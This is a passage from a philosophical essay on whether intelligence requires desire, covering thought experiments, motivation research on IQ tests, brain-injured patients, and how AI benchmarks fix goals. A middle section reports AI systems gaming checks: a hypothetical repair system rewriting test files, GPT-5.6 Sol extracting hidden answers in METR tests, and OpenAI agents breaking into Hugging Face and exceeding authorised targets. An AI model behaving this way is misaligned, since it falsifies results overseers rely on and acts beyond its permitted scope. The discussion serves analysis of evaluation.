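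Strawson's Weather Watchers have wants, although people sometimes cite them as minds without any. He used them to argue that a desire need not dispose anyone to act. Sabine Döring and Bahadir Eker hold that a desire is a disposition to act, and the blog post describes the Weather Watchers as a counterexample that seems to have bothered them. If Strawson is right, the Weather Watchers meet the condition in the ownership claim. If Döring and Eker are right, the Weather Watchers want nothing, and the ownership claim implies that they have no intelligence, however well they can tell from the clouds that it will rain by evening. That conclusion is hard to accept, because it denies them intelligence for lacking something that plays no part in forecasting.

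To apply the relativity claim to a Weather Watcher, we need a goal it could reach. It can't reach a goal that requires moving, but it can reach a correct forecast by thought alone. McCarthy's definition fits a Weather Watcher quite well, since the definition covers only the computational part of an ability, which presumably doesn't include being able to move.

Conditional ability is harder to apply. We could say that a Weather Watcher would shelter from the hail if it could walk, but by the same reasoning a toadstool can climb walls, because it would do so if it had legs, eyes and Romeo's brain. Milligan raises a similar worry about desires. If the conditions that trigger a disposition are too broad, everyone who wants something is disposed to bring it about, because they would do so if they were able. To exclude toadstools, the "if" in a conditional ability may cover only changes that let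 a being use an ability it already has, not changes that give it the ability. A Weather Watcher needs no new parts to forecast rain, so it has that ability however we read the "if".

### Answers from a table

A third case suggests that a machine can succeed at a task without being intelligent. In the Turing Test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block described a machine that would pass this test but, he argued, has no intelligence. He used "intelligence" to mean having thought or reason at all, not having more of it than someone else.

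Block's programmers start from all the strings of sentences that people could type in an hour. They keep every string that reads as a conversation in which one party's contributions are sensible, perhaps by asking what his Aunt Bertha would reply, and store these in the machine. When the judge types a sentence A, the machine picks at random one of the strings that begin with A and types its second sentence, B. When the judge answers with C, the machine picks a string that begins with A, B and C and types its fourth sentence, and so on until the hour is up.

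Nobody could build this machine. An hour of typing at 200 keystrokes a minute on a thirty-key keyboard allows 30¹²⁰⁰⁰ different strings, a number with 17,726 digits, and even the sensible ones would be far too many to store. But the number is finite, and Block's argument requires only that the machine be possible in principle. He says the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". Any clever pun it makes is one that a programmer thought of and put in.

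The ownership claim leads to the verdict Block wants, since a table of sentences presumably wants nothing, but it does so for the wrong reason. Block also imagines someone who understands only English but has memorised replies in Chinese. Even if this person longs to be a brilliant talker in Chinese, so that the goal is their own, the brilliance still belongs to whoever wrote the replies. Similarly, Block's chess player Jones plays two grandmasters at once, with White against one and Black against the other, and copies each one's moves against the other. However much Jones wants to win, his good moves are no evidence that he understands chess.

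The relativity claim raises no problem here, because it requires only that a judge have some goal, such as sensible conversation. But if intelligence were only a conditional ability, the machine would be intelligent, which is hard to accept, because it can reply sensibly to whatever anyone might type. To avoid that verdict, a defender of conditional ability has to add a requirement about how the ability works, as Pinker did with his truth-obeying rules. Block thinks that the machine lacks a certain "richness" of information processing, which may have to do with general principles of learning and problem solving. He does not list wanting as part of this richness, though he admits that he cannot say much more about it.

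One reply to Block, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, accepts that the machine lacks intelligence but argues that its linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner workings, shows this. A judge might expose this by asking about this morning's news, for instance. Block had already answered that a Robinson Crusoe who has heard no news for twenty-five years can still be intelligent. On either view, giving the machine a desire would not supply what it lacks.

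### A sleeping mathematician

Dreamless sleep is the best case for conditional ability. A sleeping mathematician proves nothing and pursues nothing, but her colleagues would not say that she loses her intelligence every night and regains it every morning. Like the locksmith on holiday, she keeps an ability that she isn't using.

Block makes this precise by distinguishing a *disposition*, which is what a system does in response to each input, from a *capacity*, which is what it does given both the input and certain internal states. The mathematician has no disposition to give a proof when asked while she is asleep, but she still has the capacity, because she would give one if she were awake and willing. Block argues that people with paralysis keep their capacity to act intelligently, and so would a machine whose program makes it believe that acting intelligently is against its interest. In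 people, the internal states have to include beliefs, desires and working limbs or speech. But Block thinks a machine's capacity might depend only on something that isn't mental, such as whether its fuses are intact. Wanting something would then be only one of the conditions that can let a system use an ability.

A defender of the ownership claim can accept nearly all of this. The sleeping mathematician still wants her daughter to get well, in the same sense that she still knows Pythagoras's theorem. If an ability can persist while unused, a desire can too. The case therefore refutes only the view that an intelligent being must always be feeling or acting on some desire.

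Block also mentions an account of intelligence that gives desires a larger part. He writes that it is plausible to regard intelligence as having beliefs, desires and other mental states that change in certain ways in response to one another and to the senses. A being with no desires would lack some of those states but might still have beliefs that change with the evidence. It is unclear from this account whether those beliefs would be enough for intelligence.

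To separate desire from ability, we need a case that removes even lasting wants. Suppose a drug removes all the mathematician's wants for an hour and affects nothing else. When it wears off, she continues the proof from the line where she stopped. The natural explanation is that she was able to continue all along. That explanation depends entirely on the assumption that the drug affects nothing else, and there is a serious argument that no drug could work that way.

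### Whether attention needs a want

Suppose the proof has a gap on its twelfth page. The mathematician could attend to thousands of facts about that page, including the typeface, the number of commas and the coffee stain, but she attends to perhaps five. She drops one idea after ten minutes because it looks hopeless, and works on another for three weeks. Her attention, persistence and sense of what is relevant make up a large part of her ability. If they depend on her caring about the proof, the drug takes away her ability along with her wants. It would still be true that she would prove it if she wanted to, but only in the way that the toadstool would climb if it had legs, because regaining the want would also restore her ability.

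In the student thesis *Is AI intelligent because of its instrumental rationality?*, Guan argues that intelligence requires motivation, not just success in reaching ends. A student can solve a mathematics problem by blindly following the procedure she was taught, and a homeowner can make a fortune because prices in the neighbourhood happened to rise. Guan concludes that intelligence arises from a network of "generative motivations" together with the ability to adapt. The examples show that intelligence takes more than success, but they don't show that the missing part is motivation. The student may be desperate for a good mark, but she lacks an understanding of why the procedure works.

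The argument from attention is better than these examples, but it conflates several ways ability might depend on caring. People probably do have to care about mathematics for years to become good at it, but once they have the ability, they can keep it after they stop caring.

Nothing is relevant without a goal, which supports the relativity claim. The number of commas in a proof is irrelevant to someone looking for a gap in the argument but highly relevant to a proofreader. However, the goal need not be one's own. If a journal editor asks a mathematician to check a proof, the request determines which facts matter, whether or not she cares about the result. Similarly, a chess program stops examining moves it rates as poor, and most people would say it doesn't care about the game.

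Caring may add persistence, at least in people. A person who doesn't care whether the gap gets filled will soon stop working on it. This is the strongest reason for tying ability to wants, but it applies much better to three weeks of work than to a moment's recognition. A passenger on a train can't help understanding the advertisement opposite, even if she would rather not. Similarly, a mathematician without wants might see at a glance that a line is false, yet never find a proof that takes patience. If so, the drug would leave her with part of her intelligence, and how large a part depends on how human minds work.

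### Paying people to try harder

Psychologists have studied a milder form of this question because they worry that intelligence tests measure how much people want to do well. *Role of test motivation in intelligence testing* (Duckworth, Quinn and colleagues, 2011) pooled randomised experiments on 2,008 people in 46 samples, comparing people who could earn a material reward for a good score with people who took the test in the usual way. Rewards raised scores by an average of 0.64 standard deviations, or 9.6 IQ points. The gain was 0.94 standard deviations in samples of below-average IQ and 0.26 in the others. Large rewards raised scores by 1.63 standard deviations and small ones by 0.16.

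Duckworth and colleagues also had observers watch fifteen-minute videos of 251 boys taking an intelligence test and rate how hard each boy was trying. Boys who tried harder scored higher and did better later in life. IQ scores accounted for 5.0 per cent of the differences in adult employment, but only 1.6 per cent after adjusting for motivation.

The pooled result has since been retracted. One of the experiments came from a 1978 paper co-written by Stephen Breuning, a child psychologist, which reported that record albums, sports tickets and portable radios raised scores. In 1987 the US National Institute of Mental Health found that Breuning had fabricated results in other work. The journal retracted the 1978 paper more than three decades later, as Retraction Watch reported in *More than three decades after misconduct ruling* (2025). Its *IQ study retracted in fallout from decades-old misconduct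 report* (2025) reports that Duckworth and her co-authors then withdrew their own article, although the problem did not affect the study of the 251 boys.

Warne (2025) explains in *The Impact of Motivation on IQ* that Breuning's paper had supplied almost a quarter of the pooled data. Without it, the average gain falls from 0.64 to 0.47. Correcting for journals' tendency to publish striking results lowers the gain to 0.16, or about 2.4 IQ points, with a margin of error that includes zero. Warne had pressed for the retraction of Breuning's paper, and he has an interest in the result because he is chief scientist at a company that sells an IQ test. But the figures come from the retraction notice that Duckworth and her co-authors signed.

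Warne puts more trust in experiments that Timothy Bates and Gilles Gignac published in 2022. They ran three randomised trials with a total of more than 1,200 adults. Payment raised scores by about 0.17 standard deviations, or 2.5 IQ points. The effect was not statistically significant in any single trial, and larger payments raised scores no more than smaller ones. People who reported more effort tended to score higher, with a correlation of about 0.28, but this may be partly because people who sense they have done well conclude that they tried hard.

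A later article, *Is trying harder enough*, describes an attempt to avoid this difficulty by asking people about their effort before the test. Among 393 adults, effort ratings given after a test correlated with scores at 0.24, while ratings given before it correlated at 0.03. In the next study, 500 adults took a three-minute test of imagining folded paper, and half of them were then offered £2 for doing better on a second version. The offer raised the effort they intended to make, but the estimated effect of effort on the score was 0.04. With 1,237 new participants and a different effort scale, the estimate was 0.27, with a margin of error from −0.07 to 0.62. The article concludes that effort does not raise scores at all. The larger study doesn't support so firm a conclusion, because its margin of error leaves room for a substantial effect.

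Not everyone agrees that incentives matter so little. Harrison, Ross and Swarthout (2026), in *Gender, Confidence, and the Mismeasure of Intelligence, Competitiveness, and Literacy*, report that financial incentives improve performance on tests of this kind on average. In a laboratory experiment in *The Importance of Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation for Measuring IQ* (2013), people spent longer on questions when they enjoyed them or earned money for them, and did better as a result. Time limits may explain some of the disagreement, since a three-minute test leaves little room to spend longer on questions. Age may matter too. Gignac (2018) found that payment made 99 adults try harder without raising their scores, and pointed out that only two of Duckworth's 46 samples consisted of adults.

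Even if extra effort turned out to add nothing, that would not show that ability can exist without wants. Everyone in these experiments wanted something. Many had volunteered, often for pay, and the rewards only made them care more than they already did. Warne himself thinks it obvious that a bored person who answers at random to finish the test sooner will score badly.

Like the psychologist C. L. Burt, both sides in the dispute think a low score caused by indifference is a faulty measurement. Duckworth and colleagues tried to estimate intelligence better by removing the influence of motivation from IQ scores. This assumes a conditional ability, so their results can't be evidence for one.

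### Patients who wait to be asked

Some people with brain damage come close to wanting nothing. The neurologist Dominique Laplane introduced the term "loss of psychic self-activation" for their condition, which others call auto-activation deficit or athymhormia. *Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation* (Riveros, Bakchine and colleagues, 2019) describes patients who speak and move very little of their own accord, take almost no initiative, lose interest in what used to motivate them and report that their minds are empty. Yet they become active for a while when someone prompts them. The damage usually affects both sides of the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain.

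Riveros and colleagues spent three years following LD, a 26-year-old man whose heart had stopped after a heroin overdose. After a fifteen-day coma, he didn't speak or start doing anything unless someone stimulated him. When asked about his feelings, he said he had none, though he might have some in an exceptionally intense situation. He spoke very quietly but could raise his voice for a while on request. Brain scans showed extensive damage to the putamen on both sides, mostly in its upper front part. The lower part of the striatum, which researchers associate with motivation, was largely intact.

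Four months after the overdose, LD had so little initiative that the examiners could complete only some of the tests. They tested him more fully at 15 and 36 months, and his drive recovered a great deal in between:

| Measure | Normal average | 15 months | 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raven's matrices (completing patterns) | 100 | 99 | 92 |
| Verbal IQ | 100 | 79 | 84 |
| Words recalled without cues | 39 | 15 | 13 |
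| Words recalled with and without cues | 46 | 40 | 40 |
| Rules named correctly in card sorting | 14 | 2 | 3 |
| Card sorting with explicit cues | 23 | 24 | 24 |

LD's score on the pattern test was average at 15 months, when he still did hardly anything unprompted. By 36 months his scores for loss of drive and emotional indifference had improved by about 75 per cent. He went shopping, chose films to watch and had dreams again. His score on the pattern test was no better, so his skill at completing patterns doesn't seem to have depended on his drive.

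LD did poorly on other tests, so it is wrong to say that the condition left his intelligence intact. He remembered few words and found few rules unless he got cues, and he had great trouble planning. These scores stayed low after his motivation returned, so he probably had trouble organising a search of his memory or for rules, rather than lacking the motivation to try. This is some evidence against the view that caring about things brings attention and persistence with it, since LD recovered much of his interest in things and still could not plan a complex task.

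LD is one patient with widespread damage, and other cases vary. Riveros and colleagues cite a patient with damage low in the pallidum, another part of the basal ganglia, who lost initiative but could plan normally. A patient with damage higher in the pallidum had the opposite pattern. *Disrupted Auto-Activation, Dysexecutive and Confabulating Syndrome* (De Witte, Engelborghs and colleagues, 2008) describes a stroke patient who lost both self-activation and planning and also produced false memories. So ability sometimes survives a severe loss of initiative, but not always.

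These patients may lack wants, or they may only fail to act on them. *Neurobehavioral Initiation and Motivation Problems After Acquired Brain Injury* describes people with adynamia, a related lack of drive after brain injury, who often know what they want to do and talk about their plans but can't get started. The neurologists Richard Levy and Bruno Dubois have suggested something similar about auto-activation, in an account that appears in *Cognitive, Emotional, and Auto-Activation Dimensions of Apathy in Parkinson's Disease*. They propose that the damage weakens the link between a reward and the behaviour that would earn it, while the patient's emotional response to the situation stays the same. Patients like this would resemble the Weather Watchers, who have desires but do nothing about them.

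LD's reports of emptiness make him a better candidate for a mind without wants, but he answered the examiners' questions, perhaps because he wanted to please them or to be left in peace. His case distinguishes activity that a person starts from activity that someone else prompts, but it does not show that ability can exist without wanting. Better tests would not solve this problem, because a person who wanted nothing and did nothing would get no score, and whenever someone completes a test, an observer can suppose that they wanted to.

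A request takes a few seconds, which is too short a time to teach anyone to complete patterns, so LD must have had that ability while he sat doing nothing. His case is like the sleeping mathematician's, except that he was awake and reported no interests that might have been dormant. If he complied without wanting to, then the ownership claim is false, and the examiner's request determined what was relevant. If he did want to comply, a want too faint for him to report was enough for an average score.

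## Whose goal a test of machine intelligence uses

The examiners who gave LD patterns to complete had a key with the right answers. Someone else could have used the same patterns to measure how long he looked at each one before choosing, and he would then have had a different score for the same behaviour.

Tests of machines work in the same way. To turn a log of what a program did into a score, a tester has to decide which results count as success, as the relativity claim implies. She usually chooses results that somebody would want outside the test, such as software that works, though like an examiner, she need not want them herself. Less obviously, the people who design, train and observe a machine may each have picked a different state as the goal.

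### Ten repair jobs

Suppose a company wants a system that repairs faulty programs. Nobody has time to read every repair, so during training the company rewards the system whenever a repaired program passes a set of automatic tests. It then gives the system ten new faulty programs. The system repairs six of them. For three others, it finds the file that contains the tests and adds a few lines that return the expected results, so the programs pass but the faults remain. It neither repairs the tenth program nor gets it to pass the tests.

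The company wants programs that work, so by its own goal the system scores six out of ten. But it was training the system to pass the tests, and by that goal the score is nine. A security consultant who is watching wants to know whether the system can get round the company's checks. She learns nothing about that from the six proper repairs, but she counts the three programs that pass the tests without working as successes, though the company counts them as failures.

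Researchers call what happened in those three jobs *specification gaming*, which means that a system meets the stated condition for success without doing what the people who stated it wanted. The system did what earned reward in training, though the company may feel cheated.

The company could also leave out the three jobs, on the grounds that they don't show whether the system can repair those programs. The system would then score six out of seven, or 86 per cent. This assumes it would have repaired the three programs about as often as it repaired the rest. If it looks for the test file only when it can't find the fault, 86 per cent is too generous, and six out of ten is fairer. If it looks for the file because that is quicker, it might have been able to repair all three, for a total of nine out of ten. The company wants to know how well the system would do if its goal were to produce working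 programs, and the log of the ten jobs doesn't show this.

### Three time horizons for one model

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, had the same difficulty with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's ability by its *50% time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day.

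In a June post, METR (2026) reported that it had detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR defines cheating as doing better by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task disallows. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. In its intermediate submissions, it also included code that revealed information about a task's hidden tests.

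METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of the attempts with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR does not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the second interval is so wide. The third figure is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks, so it does not show that the model can do nearly seven weeks of a person's work. As of early October 2026, METR does not appear to have published a time horizon for any later model.

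METR calculated the first and third figures from the same attempts, and they differ only in what counts as success. With a thousand tasks, some a year long, METR could make the intervals around both figures much narrower, but the figures would still differ if the model still cheated.

A firm that wants working software has good reason to prefer the 11.3 hours, because it gains nothing from an answer that the model copied out of the test. A security team would not want to treat the same attempts as failures, since getting at hidden source code takes skill and is the kind of thing the team has to guard against. METR itself wanted to know whether the model could automate AI research completely. It judged that the model could not, but it had to rely on other test scores that OpenAI shared with it and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. (OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication.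 METR says that it changed none of its conclusions as a result.)

METR's definition of cheating covers both using a method the task disallows and exploiting a bug that nobody had thought of. In the first case, the model fails at the stated goal, because that goal included the constraint, just as the goal of the person with the jugs in the drought included not tipping any water away. In the second, the model may have met the stated goal and failed only at the intended one. METR also thinks that prompts and the exact wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so GPT-5.6 Sol may have cheated on some tasks that it could have solved properly.

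OpenAI has since tested its models for the same tendency. In July 2026 a large group of its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond the target it is authorised to work on. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, did so 48 per cent of the time and that its successor, GPT-6 Astra, never did. These are a company's figures for its own products. The test also reverses the usual scoring, because a model that gives up on an impossible task does well.

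### The coin and the wall

The repair system did well when judged by its reward but badly when judged by what its designers wanted. In an older experiment, an agent did badly by both standards but was still very good at something. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained this agent on CoinRun, a simple video game, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which gives the only reward in the game, worth 10.

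In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall. Langosco and colleagues then placed it at random reachable spots in new levels. The agent still avoided enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level.

They call this *goal misgeneralisation*. The agent keeps its abilities in a new environment but seems to pursue a different goal from the one its reward expressed. This differs from specification gaming, in which the system gets a high reward but the reward fails to capture what the designer wants. In CoinRun the reward was right, but the agent got little of it once the coin had moved.

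One could describe the agent's goal as reaching the wall or as moving right. To find out which description fitted better, Langosco and colleagues made levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept going right through it each time.

Another part of the same program suggested a different goal. The agent consisted of an *actor*, which chooses the moves, and a *critic*, which estimates how much reward will follow. The critic's estimates were highest when the agent stood just to the left of the wall, and they did not discernibly depend on whether a coin was in view. The actor ran straight past that spot. Anyone judging the agent by its own goal has to decide whether to infer that goal from the actor or the critic.

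The agent mostly failed if the goal was the coin, but it succeeded 114 times out of 114 if the goal was to keep moving right. We can't use the training levels to decide which score is fair, because both goals earn the same reward on those levels. If a test had used only levels like those, the agent would have scored well and nobody would have noticed that there were two goals.

In a second experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then let it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. Excluding cases in which the red line was in the way, it went to the gem 89 per cent of the time in 102 trials. They had always rewarded the colour and shape together, so the reward did not determine which choice was correct. Only the designer could say whether she had meant lines or yellow things, and she might never have thought about it.

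The CoinRun agent's failure could still be a sign of incompetence. Langosco and colleagues tested whether incompetence can be distinguished from competent pursuit of a different goal, using a method from Orseau and colleagues that estimates the probability that a system is an agent rather than a device. In a small grid world, one policy had learned to reach a fixed square and kept going there after the goal moved. The method gave a probability of 0.9999 that this policy was an agent. Another policy had memorised a single route and got stuck when it started elsewhere, and its probability was only about 0.07. The agent that ran past the coin resembles the first policy much more than the second, but nobody has done this calculation for CoinRun, and Langosco and colleagues say that it quickly becomes impractical in large environments.

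The agent does seem to lack something, since it did not hedge between two possible goals, but this criticism also assumes a goal. Suppose an employer has paid a woman only at the end of corridors, where a coin lay beside the wall. She can't know whether the money was for the coin or for reaching the end. If she now sees a coin halfway along, she will probably pick it up and then walk on, in case either was what the employer wanted. Not hedging is a shortcoming in someone who is trying to please whoever pays her, but there is no reason to hedge if the only goal is to move right.

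Agents can be trained to go for the coin if its position varies in training. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent did far better if the coin was in a random place in just 2 per cent of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) later repeated the experiment and found the same failure. It also found that an agent could cope with coins anywhere in the level if the coins in training had been spread over the rightmost fifth. In both cases, the training levels contained evidence that the reward was for the coin.

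*CoinRun* (2023) reports as a success that its agent generalised to pursuing the coin. The agent trained on levels where the coin was always at the right, then continued learning on levels where the coin had moved, but received no information about rewards there. No reward it received distinguished the coin from the end of the level, so its preference for the coin presumably came from the learning algorithm. Someone who wanted a machine that always goes right would call the same result a failure.

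### Games without instructions

OpenAI's model received written tasks, and the agent in CoinRun received rewards. ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games released in March 2026, appears to give the player neither. Its maker, the ARC Prize Foundation, continues co-founder François Chollet's attempt to measure how efficiently a system learns new skills. The foundation writes in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that the player is "never told the objective nor provided instructions".

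Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can use up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The games contain no letters, numbers or familiar symbols. The player has to find out what the controls do, how the objects behave and what completes a level. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

In the game ls20, the player has to find a way to a target square. The player must also match the target's colour, shape and rotation, as jyesawtellrickson explains in *ARC-AGI 3 2025 July Demo*, but nothing on the screen states this. According to ARC Prize, a player who moved at random would complete the first level once in 355 attempts.

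A player can easily pursue the wrong goal in ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes how OpenAI's GPT-5.5 played the game ls20 as if it were Breakout, an old arcade game about knocking out bricks with a ball, and scored 0. In another game, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 correctly worked out how to rotate and place shapes, but then tried to make whole shapes overlap when the level required something else. It also scored 0, and nobody measured how good it was at making shapes overlap.

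ARC-AGI-3 gives players the goal of winning but doesn't explain what counts as winning. The official prompt for AI models includes the sentence "Your goal is to win." ARC Prize asked its human testers to solve the games as well as they could, and paid them $5 for each one they solved on top of a fee for the session. In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) recorded people thinking aloud as they played, and told them that the goal of each game was unknown and that they should try to win. So every player was told to meet a condition that somebody wanted them to meet, and had to find out what that condition was.

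### From half a per cent to nearly everything

ARC Prize scores a player by the number of actions it needs. If people typically complete a level in 10 actions and a model needs 100, the model scores the square of 10/100, or 1 per cent, for that level. Harder levels count for more. ARC Prize reports that humans can solve all the games, which is partly a result of how it chose them. Ten people tried each candidate game, and a game qualified only if at least two of them completed every level, so the claim does not mean that a typical person solves every game.

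The scores of AI models have risen very quickly. The results below are all for a set of 55 games that ARC Prize does not publish:

| Model | Test conditions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, the best model at release in March 2026 | Official test at release | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.5 | Standard harness | 0.43% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard harness | 7.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Standard harness | 62.7% |
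| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Provider's harness | 99.9% |

A *harness* is the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The provider's harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a large gain for GPT-5.6 Sol from the same two features. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many people compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, although the scores came from different harnesses.

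Unlike METR's three time horizons, Astra's two scores differ because of how much of the surrounding software counts as part of the system. The goal is the same, since the winning conditions are identical under both harnesses. The choice of where to draw the system's boundary is like the one between the chess player and the bookmaker who whispered to him.

With the provider's harness, one version of Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to continue to need fewer actions than machines. Liu and colleagues reported in October that models with well-designed harnesses also score close to the maximum on the 25 published games, which are easier. ARC-AGI-3 therefore no longer supports the argument that machines cannot work out what an unfamiliar game requires.

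Counting actions reflects a choice about what matters. The ARC Prize Foundation calls that choice opinionated, since one could also count time, computing power or risk. Astra's run with the standard harness cost about $26,000, or roughly $470 for each of the 55 games. The human testers cost less than $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. The people were therefore the better choice for someone who wanted the games solved as cheaply as possible.

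ARC Prize and METR also treat shortcuts differently. In an example from the ARC Prize Foundation, a model finds an exploit that completes a 20-action level in two actions. The foundation would count the level as complete but cap the model's credit at slightly more than the human standard. METR would presumably call the same exploit cheating and record a failure.

Some of the human testers also seem to have pursued a goal of their own. They moved quickly from game to game, put little effort into each, and often gave up on hard games to try more easy ones. The ARC Prize Foundation thinks they misunderstood how the payments worked, and excluded their sessions from the analysis. Someone who wanted as many $5 bonuses as possible in 90 minutes might have played much the same way. Excluding these people makes sense if the aim is to measure how well people play when they try to win each game. But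 it resembles METR's second method more than its first, because ARC Prize discarded the sessions instead of counting them as failures.

### Discovering a goal and forming one

The ARC Prize Foundation lists "Goal-Setting" among the four abilities that its games test. It defines this as identifying interesting or desirable future states without explicit instructions, and says that the player must use its "own intrinsic drive and environmental cues" to decide what to aim for. That sounds as if the player must want something. An earlier report from the foundation, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), uses the term "goal acquisition". The foundation's page on Astra describes identifying target states "with only sparse rewards" and does not mention drive.

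The later wording describes the games better. A player *discovers* a goal if she finds out a condition that someone has already fixed, and she can be wrong about it. She *forms* a goal if she adopts an aim that nobody has fixed for her. She may choose badly, but there is no existing answer for her to get wrong. In ls20, the designer wrote the winning condition into the program before anyone played, so a player discovers it, just as she discovers what a key does or which objects block the way.

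Recordings by Liu and colleagues show players working out the goal of a game level. They found 57 occasions in 144 successful human games when the player had not yet worked out the goal, and 83 in 119 successful games by models with harnesses. The model had at least one candidate goal on 79 of its 83 occasions, compared with 36 of 57 for people. In a game called AR25, for example, a model based on Claude noted that the goal was unknown. It considered aligning a shape with a target and fitting the shape into a template, then learned from the game's responses what completed the level. Someone deciding how to spend a free afternoon may also list candidates, but nothing will later show her which one was correct.

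Players form limited goals as they play. In TU93, a game with moving enemies, one person noticed that an enemy seemed to follow her path and planned to lead it on a detour. Nobody had told her to do that, but she adopted the plan in order to win and would have had no reason to keep it if it had stopped helping. ARC-AGI-3 is badly suited to testing whether a system can form goals that do not serve one it already has, because its games have what ARC Prize calls "closed-ended mechanics and goals".

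Suppose a player of ls20 loses interest in the target and decides to visit every open square exactly once. She explores the maze, plans a route, corrects it twice and succeeds. ARC-AGI-3 would give her 0 for the level, the same score as someone who pressed keys at random and never reached the target.

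## Whether machines want what they achieve

The player who ignores the target in ls20 and visits every open square wants to do so. A program could press the same keys in the same order, but many philosophers would say that it never wanted anything. If they are right about every machine, and the ownership claim is also true, then however well a machine scores, it is not intelligent.

### Needs and feelings

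The American philosopher John Haugeland gave the best-known statement of this scepticism in *Understanding Natural Language* (1979), where he wrote that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers "don't give a damn". He was writing about language, and he thought that nobody can properly follow a story about shame or loyalty unless their own life can go well or badly, and that a computer has no such life.

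The British philosopher Margaret Boden defended a similar claim in *The Margaret Boden Lecture 2018*, arguing that computers can't care about anything because needs are the basis of caring. People share most of their needs, and although their goals vary widely, they accept those goals only in relation to their needs. *Robot says*, the essay that came out of the lecture, identifies computers' inability to have needs, cravings or desires as the obstacle to all-powerful AI. But in a line that The New York Times quoted in *Margaret Boden, Philosopher of Artificial Intelligence, Dies at 88* (2025), Boden gave a different reason, writing that a computer's "goals" are "empty of feeling".

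These are two separate arguments:

- Nothing matters to a being that needs nothing. Computers need nothing. So nothing matters to them.
- Nothing matters to a being that feels nothing. Computers feel nothing. So nothing matters to them.

A being could have needs without feelings, or feelings without needs. A tomato plant needs water but presumably feels nothing. An immortal being that nothing could harm might need nothing and still enjoy music. So the argument from needs might not apply to a robot that had to find its own fuel, even if the argument from feeling still did.

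*Meh bots*, a reply to Boden on the blog Conscious Entities (2018), agrees that no current computer has anything quite like human motivation, but objects that she doesn't explain convincingly why human motives are special or why computers can't have them. The objection is fair against the argument from feeling, since saying that a computer's goals are empty of feeling only asserts the premise. The argument from needs is stronger, but its second premise looks false at first, because a calculator needs a charged battery in the same sense that a car needs petrol. Boden must mean that a flat battery isn't bad *for the calculator*, though it is bad for the shopkeeper who wanted a price.

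Enactivists try to explain this difference between a calculator and a plant. They hold that minds grow out of the activity by which living things keep themselves alive. The standard example, from the biologist Francisco Varela and the philosopher Evan Thompson, is a bacterium swimming towards sugar. Sugar is food only because the bacterium's chemistry uses it to rebuild the bacterium. If the rebuilding stops, the bacterium falls apart, so a lack of sugar is a problem for it whether or not anybody else wants it to live. Ezequiel Di Paolo, another enactivist, added in 2005 that the system must also be able to detect that it is heading for breakdown and act to prevent it. A calculator stays intact without doing anything to maintain itself, and any problem it helps to solve belongs to the person using it.

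Enactivists in effect replace wants with needs in the argument from desire, while keeping step (5)'s requirement that they be the solver's own. Their account explains well why a drought is a problem for a plant, but it handles goals that conflict with survival less well. A hunger striker's cause is his own, even though pursuing it is killing him. Enactivists can reply that only a living being could come to have such a cause, but that needs further argument, because the cause no longer serves the process of self-maintenance that was supposed to make it his.

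An enactivist could also accept that a machine had problems of its own, for example if a robot had to replace its own worn parts and could detect when it was failing. If no present machine has such problems, that counts against their intelligence only if intelligence requires solving problems of one's own.

### Four theories of desire

Haugeland and Boden rely on the ordinary idea of caring. Philosophers have developed more precise theories of desire, and whether a machine wants what it achieves depends on which of them is true.

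According to the *disposition theory*, wanting something is being disposed to bring it about. In Robert Stalnaker's 1984 version, someone who wants an outcome is disposed to act in ways that would tend to produce it if her beliefs were true. Bill wants to see his grandmother, so he boards the bus that he thinks goes to her house, even if he has misread the timetable. This theory requires little more than the pattern of behaviour that Dennett's intentional stance picks out.

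On the *pleasure theory*, someone who wants something tends to be pleased when it happens and disappointed when it doesn't. Strawson's Weather Watchers have these feelings about the weather, so they have wants in this sense.

On the *good-based theory*, to want something is to see it as good. This explains why people can usually give reasons for what they want. It fits less well with a smoker who craves a cigarette and sees nothing good in having one.

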